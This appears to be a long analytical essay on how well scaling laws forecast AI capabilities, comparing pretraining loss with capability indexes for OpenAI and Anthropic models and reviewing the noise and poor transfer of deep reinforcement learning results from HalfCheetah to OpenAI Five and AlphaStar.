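Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reviewed existing results on 46 tasks and found predictable scaling in 39% of them. On the rest, scores jumped, got worse with scale, changed direction or showed no clear trend. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment, such as measuring loss on a different collection of text, could also change the pattern.

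Choosing between options is easier, as it was with loss. Magnusson and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, trained models on 25 different collections of text and tested whether small models could identify the better collection for a model with a billion parameters. Ranking the collections by the scores of models with 150 million parameters was correct in about 80% of pairwise comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. None of eight methods based on scaling laws did better for the same compute. When the small models were scored by the probability they gave to the right answer instead of by accuracy, more than 80% of the comparisons on several well-known tests, including HumanEval and MMLU, became predictable with a ten-thousandth of the large model's compute.

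Other work from 2025 supports the case for better measures. *Signal and Noise* found that small experiments were more reliable on tests where models differed by a lot compared with the random variation during training. Averaging the scores of several snapshots from one run reduced the error, as did dropping the noisiest parts of a test. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* counts a problem as solved if any of several attempts succeeds, so small models can score above zero. With 3,000 attempts, the smallest model in the example would have a 63% chance of solving a given sum at least once. A lab can therefore find a regular curve for many tasks if it knows in advance which tasks it cares about and has a good test for them. Ganguli and colleagues had already noted in 2022 that the overall loss was far more predictable than particular abilities.

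### Equal loss, unequal ability

All of these forecasts concern the base model that pretraining produces, but labs rarely sell base models. Since late 2024, the leading labs have put increasing effort into reasoning models, which they train with RL to write out long reasoning before they answer. This training can greatly raise a model's scores without improving the base model's loss.

Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, published Anthropic's record of pretraining loss and compared it with OpenAI's in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He was replying to Pachocki's proposal that labs use loss to set common limits, which they would not cross until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining,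 but objects that loss does not depend on the RL stage at all.

His comparison uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score calculated from many tests. The method behind the index, called item response theory, comes from educational testing. It estimates the difficulty of every test and the ability of every model together, so that a model earns more credit for passing hard tests than easy ones. According to the reference page *Epoch AI*, Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of tests, most of them internal, and its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones. These are the figures given in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's post:

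| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The OpenAI losses cannot be compared with the Claude losses because each lab measures loss on its own code, as oaoage points out in *Anthropic の研究* (2026). The pattern is the same within each company. For example, o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o, although their losses are almost identical. Lorica attributes much of that gain to RL in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026).

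Anthropic built the index and was arguing against relying on loss alone, so its choice of examples deserves some suspicion. It also tested Claude models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in their public one. That could distort a comparison between the companies, but it can't explain a 22-point gap between two OpenAI models. A better objection is that the reasoning models also use more compute for each answer, so some of the gap comes from longer answers, which customers have to pay for each time.

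OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 as its largest model so far, with improvements mainly in pretraining. Weights & Biases, a company that makes software for tracking training runs, describes a team that thought of pretraining as compression, trusted loss over task-based tests, and expected small improvements in loss to bring large changes in behaviour. Anthropic's figures partly support that expectation. The loss fell by 0.028 from GPT-4o's level and the index rose by 10 points, so more pretraining still improved ability. But o3's gain on the index was more than twice as large, with a base model hardly better than GPT-4o's.

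GPT-4.5 cost developers $75 per million input tokens, against $2.50 for GPT-4o, and OpenAI withdrew it from its developer service in July 2025. It's hard to call this a failure of scaling laws, because even a perfect forecast of GPT-4.5's loss would not have shown that a cheaper method would overtake the model within months.

None of this means that loss is uninformative. The later Claude models in 机器之心's account line up fairly well:

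| Anthropic model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Ranking the models by loss gives the same order as ranking them by ability, but the size of each drop in loss doesn't match the size of the gain in ability. From Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, loss fell by 0.002 and the index rose by 4.7 points. The next two drops in loss were much larger, but the index rose by only 2.8 and 2.0 points. An unreleased model from August 2026 had almost the same loss as Fable 5.2 but scored 3.6 points lower.

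Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates that roughly half of the progress in open-weight reasoning models came from something other than lower loss. Among models whose base models had the same loss, scores on the public capability index rose 52% as fast over time as the best scores overall, with a confidence interval of 35 to 75%. The result was about the same whether Ivanov measured loss on code, web pages or other text. Ivanov is unsure that the figure applies to the leading labs' closed models, and open models may gain an unusual amount after pretraining by learning from stronger ones.

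### OpenAI's loss record

A scaling law also depends on a fixed recipe, and labs change their recipes all the time. Pachocki's post shows the effect on a forecast over several years, using the loss of OpenAI's base models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of the company's own code. *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线* (杨, 2026) reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, reached 0.761, and an unreleased model reached 0.732. These losses mean that GPT-3.5 gave the correct token a probability of about 37% (geometric mean), and GPT-6.2 Astra about 47%.

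Pachocki matches abilities to these levels. Fluent conversation came at 0.99 and effective step-by-step reasoning at 0.91. Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics came below 0.8, and at about 0.76 the models began solving long-standing open problems. He expects further new abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, and thinks nobody has tests for them yet. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the axis. That seems right, since Pachocki could label the axis because the models already existed.

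In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) and a colleague fitted two straight lines to the losses of the released models by date. They did the analysis for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Until February 2026 the loss fell by about 0.022 a year, and afterwards by about 0.156 a year, or 7.1 times as fast. At the earlier pace, getting from o3's loss to GPT-6.2 Astra's would have taken more than six years. According to 机器之心, METR put the range of plausible speed-ups at roughly 4 to 10 times.

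Capability did not speed up when loss did, so a lab that inferred the pace of one from the other would have been wrong in both 2024 and 2026. Epoch AI found that the best score on the public capability index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, when OpenAI's loss was nearly flat. Epoch AI's more detailed *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found a speed-up on three of four measures. Separate trends for reasoning models and other models fitted those three best, with the reasoning models improving two to three times as fast. The three measures focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and RL is easiest to apply. In 2026, when the loss began to fall several times faster, METR saw no comparable speed-up in the capability index.

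### Why the loss began to fall faster

The chart does not establish the cause because its horizontal axis is time. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) asks for the same plot against training compute, which would show whether the new models lie further along an old curve or on a new, lower one.

More compute is the simplest explanation for the fall in loss of about 16% between o3 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Kaplan's 2020 formula, which sets no floor on loss, implies that this would take about 30 times as much compute. Under the refitted Chinchilla equation, no increase in compute would cut a Chinchilla-sized model's loss by 16%, because less than 8% of that loss is avoidable. Nobody fitted either formula to OpenAI's code, so the compute actually needed could be far from what either implies. Still, the increase in compute would have to be large to explain the fall by itself.

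Better recipes probably account for much of the fall, and the evidence for that is stronger at Anthropic. According to 机器之心, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ FLOP each. Loss fell from 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 0.237 for Fable 5.2. By Kaplan's formula, compute alone would have had to grow 26-fold to produce that drop. If Fable 5.2 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP and compute explained the whole drop, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have used less than 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, at most about seven times as much as Chinchilla used in 2022. That is implausibly little for a leading model of early 2025. Kaplan thinks algorithms have improved so fast that a run's total compute is now a much worse guide to ability than its loss.

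A scaling law is still useful for measuring such improvements. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates a natural method with invented numbers. A lab trains a model with its 2026 recipe on 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It then uses the curve for its 2025 recipe to estimate how much compute the old recipe would have needed to match the result. If the answer is 10²⁶ FLOP, the new recipe is about three times as efficient.

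The lab can't use the old curve to predict that factor, and small experiments can understate it because some changes help more at larger scale. In another of Davidson's invented examples, a new network design saves about 10% at 10²⁰ FLOP but makes training four times as efficient at 10²⁵. A lab that tested the design only on small models might well have dropped it.

OpenAI may also have been catching up. gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. In about March 2026 it finished a model codenamed Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. By then the company also had far more computing power than its last successful pretraining run had used, so it could follow Spud with several larger runs in quick succession. gw considers this the leading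 explanation and faults METR for leaving it out.

The loss record fits that story well. Mowshowitz notes that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and that GPT-5.5 scored about the same as GPT-4.5. So part of the 2026 fall only brought OpenAI's regular models to a level it had reached a year earlier with GPT-4.5, which was too expensive to keep selling. On this view, the average over the whole period is a better guide than either slope. From GPT-3.5 in late 2022 to GPT-6.2 Astra in late 2026, the loss fell by roughly 0.06 a year, well above METR's first figure and well below its second.

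Anthropic's record supports the same conclusion. Its loss fell from 0.313 for the first Claude in March 2023 to 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, or 0.018 a year. From there to Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, it fell by about 0.025 a year, roughly 1.4 times as fast. The recent decline looks steeper with unreleased models included, at about 0.043 a year from April 2026 to the best internal model in November. That is a real acceleration, if so few points can show one, but it is far less than sevenfold. If a general breakthrough in pretraining explained OpenAI's curve, one would expect a similar bend in the curve of its closest competitor.

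The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the 2024 speed-up in the capability index came mostly from OpenAI. Anthropic's progress sped up in late 2025, also by about a factor of two. Each lab sped up once, perhaps when it adopted large-scale RL, so a chart of the best model from any lab can make two separate changes in training recipe look like continuous acceleration.

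Some of the bend could also come from the measurement, as Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suspects. Mowshowitz doubts it but acknowledges that OpenAI's sample of code is small. OpenAI also switched to a larger vocabulary with GPT-4o. A larger vocabulary usually splits the same text into fewer, longer tokens, each of which is harder to predict, so the loss per token can rise even if the model is no worse. If OpenAI did not correct for this, the chart hides some progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and makes the early years look too flat. A lab can also lower its loss on code by putting more code in the training data. Kaplan adds that changing the learning rate late in training can shift the loss without affecting how well the model performs after RL.

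Finally, AI systems may have begun to speed up pretraining research. Pachocki expects their contributions to grow and thinks many basic advances could come in quick succession as early as 2027. Under the catch-up explanation, the loss should go back to falling more slowly once OpenAI has used up its stored research and spare compute, whereas the fast pace should continue if AI is doing more and more of the research. The two explanations are hard to tell apart through November 2026, and the catch-up explanation needs fewer new assumptions.

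The first premise of the argument about investment holds only in a narrow form. A lab that keeps its recipe can forecast the loss of its next, larger run and, if it has good tests, often some of the test scores as well. Such forecasts help a great deal when approving the budget for a particular run. But OpenAI could not have used them in 2023 to predict that its loss would hardly change for almost three years, or that its models would improve so much in the meantime.

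## Why deep reinforcement learning results were noisy and tied to one task

In 2020, a lab would have struggled to forecast the results of a large deep RL run. Results from small runs varied so widely that it was hard to fit a curve to them, and a good result on one game did little to predict performance on the next. Researchers had documented both problems well by then. The best counterevidence came from two very large projects, OpenAI Five and AlphaStar, which kept improving as their developers added compute.

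### How identical runs come apart

Two RL runs that differ only in their random seed soon see different data, because each agent's actions determine which screens and rewards it meets next. For example, two agents might start in a maze with slightly different weights. One drifts left, finds a small reward and becomes more likely to go left again, so most of its later experience comes from the left side. The other does the same on the right, where there may be a much larger reward. Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019) note in *Let's Play Again* that poor starting weights or a few bad random actions early in training can leave an agent permanently stuck with a mediocre strategy.

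Rare rewards widen the spread in results between runs with the same code and settings. Suppose random play reaches the only reward in a game once in 1,000 episodes on average, and the agent learns nothing until it does. Half the runs will reach the reward within 693 episodes, one in ten will reach it within 105, and one in ten will need more than 2,300. If the lab stops every run at 1,000 episodes, 37% will have learned nothing, while the luckiest will have had nearly all that time to improve.

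Agents like DeepMind's early Atari player are also unstable because they train partly on their own estimates. Suppose two actions are each worth 10 points, and the network's estimate for each is equally likely to be 2 too high or 2 too low. The higher estimate will be 12 three times out of four and 8 otherwise, for an average of 11. Training uses that higher estimate as part of the target for the previous screen, so the error spreads backwards through the game. The estimates also change with every update, so the targets do too. Real rewards can eventually correct the errors, but much sooner in some runs than in others.

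Long games add the problem of credit assignment, or working out which actions earned the reward. Suppose an agent is rewarded only for winning, and one move raises its chance of winning from 50% to 51%. Detecting that gain at two standard errors would take about 20,000 games with the move and 20,000 without it. The simplest methods make every action more likely after a win and less likely after a loss, so they also encourage mistakes made in won games and discourage good moves made in lost ones. These errors cancel out over enough games, but a small experiment may end long before then.

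### One algorithm against itself

*Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017) contains the best-known measurements of this scatter. The researchers tested four popular algorithms (TRPO, PPO, DDPG and ACKTR) on simulated bodies that earn reward mainly by moving forward. These included HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, and Hopper, a single leg that can fall over.

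"Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters" reports a test in which TRPO, an algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy, was trained on HalfCheetah ten times with the same settings and different random seeds. The ten runs were split into two groups of five, and the learning curves, which plot return against training time, were averaged within each group. The two averages were far apart. A t-test, which compares the gap between two averages with the scatter inside each group, gave t = −9.09 and p = 0.0016 when averaged over the whole of training. Most researchers would take that as strong evidence that one algorithm was better than another, but both groups used the same algorithm and differed only in their seeds.

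The p-value is a little misleading. There are 126 ways to split ten runs into two groups of five, so the most lopsided split turns up by chance about 0.8% of the time, five times the p-value. The test shows that averages over five seeds can mislead badly, but not how often they do. The result also depends on the task. Islam, Gomrokchi and colleagues (2017), in *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control*, report the same t and p for HalfCheetah, almost certainly from the same runs, since the two papers share several authors. On Hopper, their split gave p = 0.18, which is no evidence of a difference.

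Averaging over five random seeds was more than usual at the time. Henderson and colleagues found some papers that averaged over fewer, and others that ran several trials but reported only the best ones. Islam and colleagues noticed that some public RL code included a tool for finding the best seed. When results vary this much between runs, reporting only the best ones can make an ordinary algorithm look like an advance.

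### How many seeds a comparison needs

In *How Many Random Seeds?*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) deliberately produced a false result as a warning. They ran the same implementation of DDPG on HalfCheetah in two groups of five seeds and compared the groups as if they were two algorithms. The first group scored higher with p = 0.031, below the usual threshold of 0.05.

They also worked out how often a real improvement goes unnoticed. Their example compares two versions of DDPG, again with five seeds each. The average returns were 3,523 and 4,905, a gap of 1,382 or 39%, and the standard deviations between seeds were 1,341 and 990. With N seeds for each version, the standard error of the gap is

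√((1,341² + 990²) / N)

With five seeds, the standard error of the gap is 745. In a one-sided test at the 5% level, the new version counts as better only if the measured gap exceeds about 1.88 standard errors, or 1,400. If the true gap is 1,382, the measured gap will fall short of that threshold 51% of the time, and the improvement will go undetected. With ten seeds, the standard error drops to 527 and the threshold to about 920, so the risk of missing the improvement falls to 19%.

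A gain of 39% is large for a single research paper, and detecting a gain half that size takes about four times as many seeds. Choosing the number of seeds in advance is also hard, because researchers often underestimate the variation between runs when they have only a few. In another example from Colas and colleagues, a bad underestimate made 7 seeds look sufficient when the experiment needed 17.

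An average score can also be one that agents rarely get. Clary and colleagues trained three algorithms on five Atari games with ten seeds each, then had every trained agent play 100 games. On Q*bert, one algorithm averaged 2,425 points, but that was among its rarest scores because the results formed two clusters and the average fell in the gap between them. On Breakout, another algorithm's scores covered almost the whole range possible on the first level.

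*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) was the largest check on published claims. The researchers trained five well-known algorithms 100 times each on a benchmark of 26 Atari games, in which an agent gets only two to three hours of play per game. Most papers using this benchmark reported the median score across the games from three or five runs, but estimating that median reliably took between 50 and 100 runs. Some of the published rankings were probably wrong. For example, CURL had appeared to beat an older algorithm, DER, but CURL's developers had reported its best score during training instead of its final one. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER the same way, it scored far higher than CURL's published result.

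Agarwal and colleagues give no overall count of how many published gains held up, and the answer differs between benchmarks. On six simulated control tasks, they found that most algorithms did not consistently rank above the algorithms they were claimed to beat, and concluded that many of the reported improvements were spurious. On Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games, several methods claimed as improvements had only a 50 to 70% chance of beating the older method on a randomly chosen game, and one had a 40 to 50% chance. A method that helps enormously on some games and does slight harm on others could score 55% on this measure and still be worth having.

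Running more seeds would have solved much of this problem, but it took a lot of compute. Five runs on each of more than 50 Atari games took over 1,000 days of GPU time. As the games became harder, researchers trained fewer agents on each, so the most impressive results often came from the fewest runs. The average over many seeds might still follow a scaling law, but the experiments needed to make a forecast would no longer be small.

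### Settings and scores that fit one task

A lab also needs to know whether a recipe that works on one task will work on another. Henderson and colleagues ran their four algorithms with default settings on four simulated bodies. These are the average returns, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| Task | DDPG | ACKTR | TRPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5,037 (3,664–6,574) | 3,888 (2,288–5,131) | 1,255 (999–1,464) | 3,043 (1,920–4,165) |
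| Hopper | 1,632 (607–2,370) | 2,546 (1,875–3,217) | 2,965 (2,854–3,076) | 2,715 (2,589–2,847) |
| Walker2d | 1,582 (901–2,174) | 2,285 (1,246–3,235) | 3,072 (2,957–3,183) | 2,926 (2,514–3,361) |
| Swimmer | 31 (21–46) | 50 (42–55) | 214 (141–287) | 107 (101–118) |

DDPG has the highest average on HalfCheetah and the lowest on the other three tasks in the table, while TRPO has the reverse pattern. A lab that chose its algorithm using HalfCheetah alone would have made the worst choice for the other three, even though all four tasks run in the same simulator and require much the same thing.

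Settings were just as hard to carry over. When Henderson and colleagues replaced PPO's policy network, which had two layers of 64 units, with one that had layers of 400 and 300 units, its return on Hopper fell from 2,790 to 61. The same change raised DDPG's return on HalfCheetah from 4,198 to 5,579. They suggest that PPO might work with the larger network if other settings changed too, so a developer has to search for good settings again after almost any change. This is a serious problem for labs that want to scale up by making the network larger.

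Results also depended on the code. With nominally the same settings, three public implementations of TRPO had average returns of 1,939, 834 and 205 on HalfCheetah. Implementations can differ in details that papers often omit, such as which optimizer trains the part of the network that estimates future reward. Advice about scaling rewards did not generalize well either. Earlier work had recommended multiplying all rewards by 0.1 when training DDPG, but Islam and colleagues got much higher returns on HalfCheetah without doing so.

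The returns in the table have no common unit, so a score of 214 on Swimmer can't be ranked against 2,965 on Hopper. The returns also may not reflect the intended behaviour. An agent can earn about 130 on Swimmer by curling up and flailing, and its learning curve will look like one from successful training.

For Atari, researchers usually convert each score to a scale on which random play is 0 and an average human player is 1:

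normalised score = (agent − random) / (human − random)

This helps, but the average across games still depends heavily on a few of them. Agarwal and colleagues found two algorithms with normalised scores above 50 on the game James Bond. In a set of 55 games, that one result adds 0.9 to the average, nearly as much as playing every game at human level. The median has the opposite weakness, since an agent can score zero on almost half the games without lowering it. (Irregular return curves are a separate difficulty, which later work on game-playing agents partly repaired by changing the measure.)

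### Agents that failed on new levels

Most RL benchmarks of the 2010s tested an agent on the same game levels it had trained on, so it was hard to tell whether the agent had learned to play or had memorised a route. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, built a game called CoinRun to test this. The player runs from left to right past obstacles to reach a coin, and a program can generate as many different levels as needed. The researchers trained agents on a fixed set of levels and tested them on new ones from the same generator. The table gives the percentage of levels that two kinds of network completed, averaged over five seeds.

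| Training levels | Small network, training levels | Small network, new levels | Larger network, training levels | Larger network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 2,000 | 92.7 | 75.6 | 97.8 | 90.9 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| A new level every time | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

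After training on 100 levels, both agents were almost perfect on those levels but failed on a third of new ones that differed only in layout. In a maze game, the gap between performance on familiar and new levels was still sizeable after training on 20,000 mazes.

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended the idea to 16 games with OpenAI's Procgen benchmark. Agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap. The researchers also imitated Atari games by giving agents the same sequence of levels in every episode. In most games, the agents became competent on the first several levels, but tests on randomly chosen levels showed that they had learned almost nothing general about the game.

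Results on Procgen also depended on settings. Rainbow, a strong Atari algorithm, learned hardly anything on Procgen with its default settings, but improved greatly once Cobbe and colleagues averaged its updates over eight parallel copies. PPO was steadier, and the version they had tuned for Procgen also did well on Atari, so settings sometimes carried over between benchmarks.

In the CoinRun table, success on new levels rises with every increase in the number of training levels, and from 500 levels upwards the larger network does clearly better than the small one. On Procgen, larger networks learned faster and generalised better fairly consistently. Part of the failure to generalise therefore came from training on too little variety. A lab can fix this if it has a program that generates new levels, but few real tasks come with one. Web text is already varied, which is probably one reason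 why, in Kaplan's experiments, a language model's loss on other kinds of text fell in parallel with its loss on the training text.

Even an agent that completed every new CoinRun level would have shown only that it could play CoinRun. None of these tests measured whether an agent that had mastered one game could learn a different one faster.

### OpenAI Five

Dota 2 is a video game for two teams of five players, each controlling a character called a hero. A game lasts about 45 minutes. OpenAI's agent, OpenAI Five, acted 7.5 times a second, so one game took about 20,000 steps. At each step it chose among 8,000 to 80,000 possible actions, and it could see only the parts of the map near its own team.

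*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes a single training run that lasted from June 2018 to April 2019. The network had 159 million parameters and learned entirely by playing against itself, facing its latest version in 80% of games and older versions in the rest. The run used 770 petaflop/s-days of compute, or 6.7 × 10²² FLOP, about a fifth of what GPT-3 used a year later. It ran on 1,536 GPUs at its peak, and *TStarBot-X* (2020), a paper from a later StarCraft project, reports that it used 172,800 CPU cores. Many of those cores ran copies of Dota 2, because the agent had to play games to generate its training data.

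In April 2019 OpenAI Five beat the world champions, Team OG, two games to none. OpenAI then opened it to the public for four days, and it won 99.4% of 7,257 games against 3,193 teams. Its wins include 3,140 games that the human players abandoned, a few of them for technical or personal reasons, but only 29 teams beat it at all. The agent played a slightly reduced version of the game, with 17 of the 117 heroes, and hand-written rules handled some decisions, including which items to buy.

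The project got past several of the difficulties that made small runs erratic, at considerable cost. A reward for winning alone would have been too rare, so members of the team who knew the game added smaller rewards for events such as collecting resources. To spread credit over time, the algorithm multiplied a reward by a factor γ for each step the agent had to wait for it. With one step every 0.133 seconds, this gives a time horizon of

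H = 0.133 seconds / (1 − γ)

With a discount factor of γ = 0.9993, the horizon is about three minutes, and a reward three minutes away counts for a little over a third as much as an immediate one. When Berner and colleagues lengthened a skilled agent's horizon to between 6 and 12 minutes, the agent won more often. So the algorithm could assign credit over thousands of steps, given enough games.

Training also needed fresh data, because experience became less useful as the policy changed. Data from a policy only eight versions old, which meant minutes in a run of many months, slowed learning considerably. Using each piece of data two or three times could halve the speed of learning, and using it eight times could prevent the agent from becoming competent at all.

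Skill rose throughout the run, from random play to beating the champions. OpenAI tracked it with TrueSkill, a rating like Elo in which a lead of 8.3 points corresponds to winning about 80% of games. Adding compute sped up learning less than the team had hoped. In early training, processing eight times as much data per update made learning about 2.5 times as fast, so reaching the same skill took roughly 3.2 times as much compute. Berner and colleagues thought the speedup might be greater later in training, when the problem becomes harder.

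The curve was of little use for forecasting because the training setup kept changing. The game's publisher released new versions, and the team altered the network, the observations and the rewards. Retraining from scratch after each change would have been far too expensive, so OpenAI transferred the old network into the new setup more than twenty times, which it called surgery. After the match it trained a second agent, named Rerun, from scratch with the final setup. Rerun took two months and 150 petaflop/s-days, a fifth of the original compute, and won more than 98% of its games against the version that had beaten the champions. It was still improving when OpenAI stopped it. A forecast based on the first run would have put the compute needed for that level of skill about five times too high.

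### AlphaStar

DeepMind's AlphaStar played StarCraft II, a strategy game in which each player builds an economy and commands an army. A player chooses one of three races, each with its own units and rules. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues estimated in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that there are about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step.

With so many choices, random exploration has little chance of success. An agent that has learned to fight with ground units will do worse at first if it tries air units, and would have to carry out thousands of correct steps by chance before it saw any benefit. DeepMind reported in *AlphaStar* (2019) that an agent without prior knowledge had almost no chance of finding successful strategies. Like today's chatbots, the AlphaStar agent therefore learned to imitate humans first, in its case from recorded games,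 and a penalty during RL kept it from straying too far from human play.

An agent trained by playing against itself can also learn to beat its latest opponent, forget how to beat an earlier one, and cycle through the same strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors. To address this, DeepMind trained a league of twelve agents. Three were the main players, one for each StarCraft race, and the other nine were trained to find weaknesses in the main players or in the league as a whole.

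Each agent trained on 32 of Google's TPU chips for 44 days. *Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning* (2022) estimates that repeating the training would cost an outside researcher about $3.2 million, excluding the cost of finding good settings. Training with five seeds, which proved too few for HalfCheetah, would therefore cost about $16 million.

DeepMind tested the agents anonymously on the game's official server at three stages:

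| Stage | Position among ranked human players |
|---|---|
| After imitation only | top 16% |
| After 27 days in the league | top 0.5% |
| After 44 days in the league | top 0.15% |

AlphaStar's average rating rose from 3,699 after imitation to about 6,050 after RL. RL added a great deal, but it depended on the human data. In smaller experiments with one race on one map, the full method reached an Elo of 1,540, compared with 936 for an agent that only imitated humans and 149 for RL with no human data. Vinyals and colleagues ran those comparisons with limited training, so they can't show how well a far longer run without human games would have done.

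### What carried over, and what scale fixed

Neither OpenAI Five nor AlphaStar could be used directly outside its own game. Each took lists of units as input and produced game commands as output, so OpenAI Five could not even be connected to StarCraft. Even within their games, AlphaStar needed a separate network for each race, and OpenAI Five learned only 17 of Dota 2's 117 heroes.

Methods and tools did carry over. OpenAI used the same training platform, Rapid, for its work on robotic manipulation, and DeepMind expected its techniques to apply in many other domains. Berner and colleagues suggested that their techniques could solve any two-team zero-sum game, provided a lab could run hundreds of thousands of simulations in parallel. Many games fit that description, but very little paid work does.

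Still, these projects do not show that large deep RL was unreliable. Both agents kept improving during training, which lasted 44 days for AlphaStar and ten months for OpenAI Five, and both then did well against human strangers. When OpenAI trained a second agent from scratch, it surpassed the first, a result the HalfCheetah experiments gave little reason to expect. Scale probably helped, because OpenAI Five learned from up to three million time steps per update, and averaging over that much play reduces the effect of any single lucky or unlucky game. On this view, Henderson and colleagues had measured the noise of small experiments, and a lab could avoid most of it by spending enough.

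That reply is a good argument against the claim that deep RL did not scale, but it is weaker evidence that anyone could have forecast the result. Two successful runs give little evidence about the spread between seeds, and labs had reason to publicise the projects that worked. Berner and colleagues plotted skill against compute afterwards, without a formula fitted in advance on smaller runs. A forecast has to rely on small experiments, and those were the noisy ones. Even a perfect forecast would have applied only to winning at Dota 2 or StarCraft. For the next task, a lab would have had to start over with a new simulator, new rewards and new settings.

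### Problems that remain in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have become more careful about statistics. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) tests agents on modified versions of Atari games. It reports the average of the middle half of the runs with a confidence interval, as Agarwal and colleagues advise. Atari scores are still often highly variable and skewed, with a few unusually good runs pulling up the overall average. In 2026, Zheng and colleagues trained each model size with ten random seeds. These practices show the noise and keep it from distorting comparisons, but labs still have to pay for the extra runs.

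Reinforcement learning is still sensitive to small details. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes current methods as brittle, data-intensive, dependent on accurate simulators, and sensitive to settings and starting weights. Small choices in the code can still determine whether an algorithm learns or fails. A survey is weaker evidence than a new experiment, but this list is close to the one Henderson and colleagues drew up in 2017. Rawat also notes that an algorithm can settle on a poor policy without any sign that it has done so. A developer whose run has stalled then has no easy way to tell whether to try another seed, change the settings or buy more compute.

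## Scaling laws found in game-playing agents

Part of the reason RL results look erratic is the way games award points. Since 2021, researchers have looked for other measures of skill that grow smoothly with compute, and they have found several. (None of these measures removes the differences between seeds, which researchers still have to average out.)

An agent's score can give a misleading picture of how fast it is learning. In StarPilot, one of OpenAI's Procgen games, the player earns 1 point for each enemy destroyed and a bonus of 10 for reaching the end of the level. Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, point out that an agent needs some skill at aiming and dodging to average 5 or 10 points, but not much more to average 15 or 20. Its score will therefore rise slowly at first and then quickly, even if the agent is learning at a constant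 pace.

### Compute as a measure of skill

Hilton and colleagues at OpenAI measured skill in units of compute. They defined an agent's intrinsic performance as the least compute with which any model in the same family can reach the same average return. Suppose averaging 10 points takes at least 10¹⁵ FLOP and averaging 20 takes at least 3 × 10¹⁵. An agent that averages 20 then has three times the intrinsic performance of one that averages 10, regardless of how the game's designer assigned points.

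With this measure, the best performance for a given amount of compute rises in a straight line by definition, so finding that line proves nothing. The definition does not determine how a network of one particular size improves with practice, though, and this is where the experiments could have failed. Hilton and colleagues found that the learning curves approximately followed

I^(−β) = (N_c / N)^(α_N) + (E_c / E)^(α_E)

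where I is intrinsic performance, N is the number of parameters and E is the number of steps the agent plays. The other symbols are fitted constants. As in the equations for language models, one term is the penalty for a small network and the other is the penalty for limited experience.

Training compute is roughly proportional to N × E, so the formula also gives the best way to divide a budget between network size and play. The optimal network size grows with compute C as

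C^(1 / (1 + α_N/α_E))

For the hard version of StarPilot, α_N is 0.453 and α_E is 0.533, so the optimal network size grows as compute to the power 0.54. With ten times the compute, the optimal network is 3.5 times larger and trains for 2.9 times as many steps.

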